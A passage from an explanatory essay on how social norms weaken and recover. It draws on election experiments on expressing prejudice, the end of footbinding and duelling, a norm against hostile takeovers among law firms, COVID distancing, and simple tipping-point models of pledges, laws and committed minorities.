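| Democrats who gave a donor nothing | 18% | 21% | 22% | 8% |

Participants who heard that Clinton had won were a third less likely to donate in public than in private. Among those who heard that Trump had won, this gap disappeared. The two groups donated in private at almost identical rates, so the news seems not to have changed people's own views but to have made some of them less afraid to show them. Those told of Trump's victory also thought anti-immigrant opinions were more common. On average, they estimated that 50.1 per cent of local voters held one such opinion, compared with 42.6 per cent among those told of Clinton's victory. In the researchers' model, the pressure to hide an opinion is proportional to 1 − 2P, where P is the share of people thought to hold it. The pressure is therefore zero when P is one half,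 which is almost exactly the average estimate of those told of Trump's victory.

The comparison alone can't show whether news of Trump's victory removed a stigma or news of Clinton's created one. An earlier experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues points to the first explanation. In the weeks before the 2016 election, participants were less willing to donate when a surveyor might see their choice, but this difference disappeared in the week after it. The researchers also asked about local opinion only after the donation, so some donors may have exaggerated how many people agreed with them.

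The Democrats were gentler towards donors who had given publicly where Trump had won, perhaps because such donors might only have been trying to fit in. For example, if the 30 per cent of people in an area who hold xenophobic views all donate, and a tenth of the others donate to fit in, only 81 per cent of donors hold those views. But in Pittsburgh donors mostly did not deserve this excuse, since participants who heard that Trump had won were not significantly more likely to donate in public than in private. Condemnation can thus weaken because witnesses imagine a pressure to conform that hardly exists, which makes the next violation easier.

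Expected condemnation fell first here, then open expression rose, and then punishment became milder. Even so, 67 to 80 per cent of participants turned the money down, depending on the version. A norm of this kind restrains only people who want to break it, so its loss is visible only in their behaviour.

Other politicians can also affect whether people feel free to speak. *The Trump Effect*, which reports a survey experiment, found that prejudiced citizens held back from expressing their prejudice when they had not seen inflammatory remarks by a politician. Such remarks emboldened them, particularly when other leaders did not object. In the case of the politician who mocks an opponent's husband, the audience may take silence from party colleagues as a sign that the joke is now allowed.

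Comparisons of attitudes before and after elections give broadly similar results. *Changing Norms Following the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) notes that after 2016, prejudice towards groups Trump had targeted became more acceptable, while both Trump and Clinton voters reported less prejudice of their own. According to PsyPost's *Donald Trump's 2024 election win increased the social acceptability of prejudice*, a similar shift followed the 2024 election. People's ratings of social groups were mostly stable, but the harshness of Trump's campaign rhetoric about a group helped explain the changes that did occur. These comparisons can't rule out other causes, so the Pittsburgh experiment remains better evidence that public news itself weakens a norm.

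### Footbinding, duels and takeovers

Families in China bound their daughters' feet from the tenth century to the turn of the twentieth, starting when a girl was around six. Binding broke the foot and folded it under, and may have killed as many as one girl in ten. Parents feared that a daughter with natural feet would find no husband. The custom ended quickly, according to Jindani and Young, who draw on work by the political scientist Gerry Mackie. Chinese intellectuals and Western missionaries attacked it in the late nineteenth century, and reformers founded societies against it. By 1908 most people opposed it, and by the 1920s hardly any families still practiced it.

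Opinion therefore seems to have turned before most families stopped binding their daughters' feet. The dates are approximate, though, and the order is hard to see because binding is permanent. The number of women with bound feet would have fallen slowly even if every family had stopped on the same day, so only the rate among the youngest girls shows how abrupt the change was.

Duelling also depended on what people thought of those who refused. Alexander Hamilton, one of the founders of the United States, opposed duelling on moral grounds, but he fought Aaron Burr in 1804 because he feared public discredit, and died the next day. Jindani and Young attribute the decline of both footbinding and duelling to industry and city life, which made people less dependent on their neighbours' good opinion. In their model, such a change can end a custom all at once if even small departures draw heavy disapproval.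 This fits footbinding and the British duel. The French duel became milder before it disappeared, and grew so safe that people laughed at it.

The same may be happening with female genital cutting in Somalia. After religious leaders endorsed a less severe form in the 1990s, it replaced the more severe form as the most common. Nobody yet knows whether this shift is a step towards ending the practice or a new norm that will last.

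In all these cases, disapproval of people who left the custom seems to have weakened before most people left it. But Jindani and Young's explanation assumes that order, and nobody measured disapproval at the time. A norm among American lawyers apparently collapsed in the opposite order. According to Cooter's *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law* (2000), established firms at first refused to organize hostile takeovers, which are attempts to buy a company against its managers' wishes. Then one firm began organizing them, and almost all the others soon followed.

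According to Cooter, most lawyers had no moral objection to the work but stayed away because respectable firms would refuse to deal with anyone who did it. In the running example, this amounts to removing the guilt. With a temptation of 1 and a sanction strength of 1, the tipping point then rises from 70 to 100 per cent, so a single defection is enough to end the norm. The other firms could have saved this norm only by punishing the first violator harder. Punishing the first family to stop footbinding would not have saved that custom for long if most families already wanted to be rid of it.

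Cooter offers the case as an illustration and gives no dates or counts of firms. The other firms may have come to see takeovers as respectable before any of them acted, in which case the first defection only revealed a change that had already happened.

### Why distancing norms faded

Some norms change because circumstances change. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives the example of handshaking, an old custom that suddenly became inappropriate when COVID-19 broke out. People also began to keep their distance and to rebuke those who came too close. As the danger receded, most went back to standing close and shaking hands.

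The running example shows how a norm can look self-enforcing during an emergency and still fade afterwards. Suppose that standing close to others is worth 1 to a person, fear of infection reduces this by 0.5, nobody feels guilty, and s is 1. The net temptation is then 0.5, so distancing lasts once more than half the population practises it. Official orders can push compliance past that point, and neighbours' rebukes then keep it there. When the fear disappears, the temptation returns to 1 and the tipping point rises to 100 per cent, so the first few people to shake hands again bring the norm down, even if everyone else would still condemn them.

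If s had been 2, distancing would have outlasted the disease, because the tipping point would have risen only to 50 per cent. The decay of distancing therefore suggests that disapproval reinforced fear but was too weak to sustain distancing without it. People also needed little persuasion to resume shaking hands once the danger passed, because the danger was why they had stopped.

### Correcting mistaken beliefs

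A norm that people wrongly believe to be unpopular can return when they learn how many others support it. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Men who learned the true figure became more willing to help their wives look for work. Months later, their wives were more likely to have applied for a job.

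Correcting people's beliefs helps only if the truth is more encouraging than what they believed. Alger (2025), in *Norms and norm change*, shows this with a model in which people care about more than their own material payoff. They dislike sacrificing more than others do, they dislike sacrificing less, and they consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do, which Alger calls a Kantian moral concern.

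Suppose that each of 20 people can contribute to a common good, losing 1 and giving everybody 0.1, including themselves. If all contribute, each ends up with 2 − 1 = 1. Let α be the weight a person puts on not doing more than others, β the weight on not doing less, and γ now the weight on the moral concern. The person contributes if the share of others who contribute is at least

(0.9 + α − γ)/(α + β).

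With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, someone whose γ is 1 contributes if at least 40 per cent of the others do. If this person believes that half the others contribute, and a campaign truthfully announces that only 30 per cent do, they will stop. If they believed that only 20 per cent contributed, and the campaign truthfully announced that 50 per cent did, they would start. Correcting beliefs about others can therefore strengthen or weaken a norm, depending on whether people had underestimated or overestimated how many others follow it.

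After a norm collapses, people who think it is dead are usually right, so there may be no encouraging facts to share. When an election shows that a once-shameful opinion is common, it is hard to restore the stigma with messages saying the opinion is still shameful. In Spain in 2024, short texts saying that other citizens, the media or politicians rejected the radical right party Vox failed to increase the stigma attached to it. The text about other citizens made the party slightly more acceptable. *Social norm change*, the introduction to a collection of research on the subject, also warns that messages about norms can backfire.

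### Pledges and laws

When nobody can gain by abandoning a norm alone, people can agree to abandon it together. Mackie argued that the societies against footbinding succeeded this way. Their members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so girls with unbound feet could find husbands among the members' sons.

A pledge like this can work even if only a small part of a town makes it. Suppose that sparing a daughter from footbinding is worth 0.4 to her family, and that the family's loss equals the share of suitable husbands whose parents insist on bound feet. If everyone insists, a family that stops alone loses 1 and gains only 0.4. In a town of 1,000 families who marry at random, more than 600 would have to pledge before a family gained by stopping. But if 100 families already arrange 70 per cent of their marriages among themselves,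 a pledge by those 100 lowers the loss to 0.3, so each of them does better by keeping the promise. Jindani and Young credit Mackie with this argument that reformers should aim at subgroups.

Pledges can also restore restraint. If ten colleagues in a party promise to criticize any member who mocks an opponent's family, each can expect support from the other nine. But they have no reason to keep the promise if speaking out would hurt them more than the group's support could make up for.

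Laws can coordinate people on a larger scale. Cooter describes an ordinance in Berkeley, California, that required owners to clean up after their dogs. The sidewalks became much cleaner, although officials never issued a citation. Cooter thinks neighbours became more willing to complain and owners came to expect complaints. Similarly, smoking largely disappeared from American airport terminals after signs went up, without official enforcement.

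In one of Cooter's diagrams, obedience can settle at either zero or 50 per cent, with a tipping point at 20 per cent. If a government persuades more than a fifth of the population that others will obey, obedience grows to 50 per cent without any fines. Adding a penalty lowers the tipping point to about 15 per cent and raises the upper outcome to about 65 per cent. The penalty therefore has a small effect if obedience has already settled at 50 per cent, but makes a large jump more likely if nobody obeys.

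An announcement changes behaviour only if people believe it, and Cooter advises officials to wait until a plan is likely to succeed. Most people in Berkeley probably already disliked dirty sidewalks, so the ordinance gave them something to cite. French smokers often ignored smoking bans like those in the United States, which Cooter attributes to fewer people having internalized the norm. China's government tried to ban footbinding in 1665 and 1847 and failed both times. A family that obeyed the 1665 ban would still have struggled to find its daughter a husband. A Venetian law of 1430 limited platform shoes to a height of three inches, but women wore ever higher ones until some exceeded 50 centimetres.

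### A committed minority

Without a law or pledge to follow, somebody has to start. In Alger's model, a population in which nobody contributes will change only if some people would contribute alone. In the example with 20 people, only those with a γ of at least 1.2 would do so. If nobody has a γ that high, nobody contributes, even if everyone agrees that contributing is right.

People who enjoy being different can also start a change, as the title of *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* (2024) indicates. But they can't be relied on to restore a norm, because they may condemn violations when few others do, then lose interest when condemnation becomes normal.

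The accomplices in the naming experiment all stuck to the researchers' instructions. Someone who repeatedly condemns a party colleague may lose friends and promotions, so a quarter of a real party would be much harder to keep together. The share needed also depends on how strongly people are tempted. In the basic running example, even 69 per cent would not be enough. In Eliaz and Spiegler's model of whataboutism, 1 per cent of a party can start a recovery wherever the norm can survive at all, because some people barely enjoy the insults.
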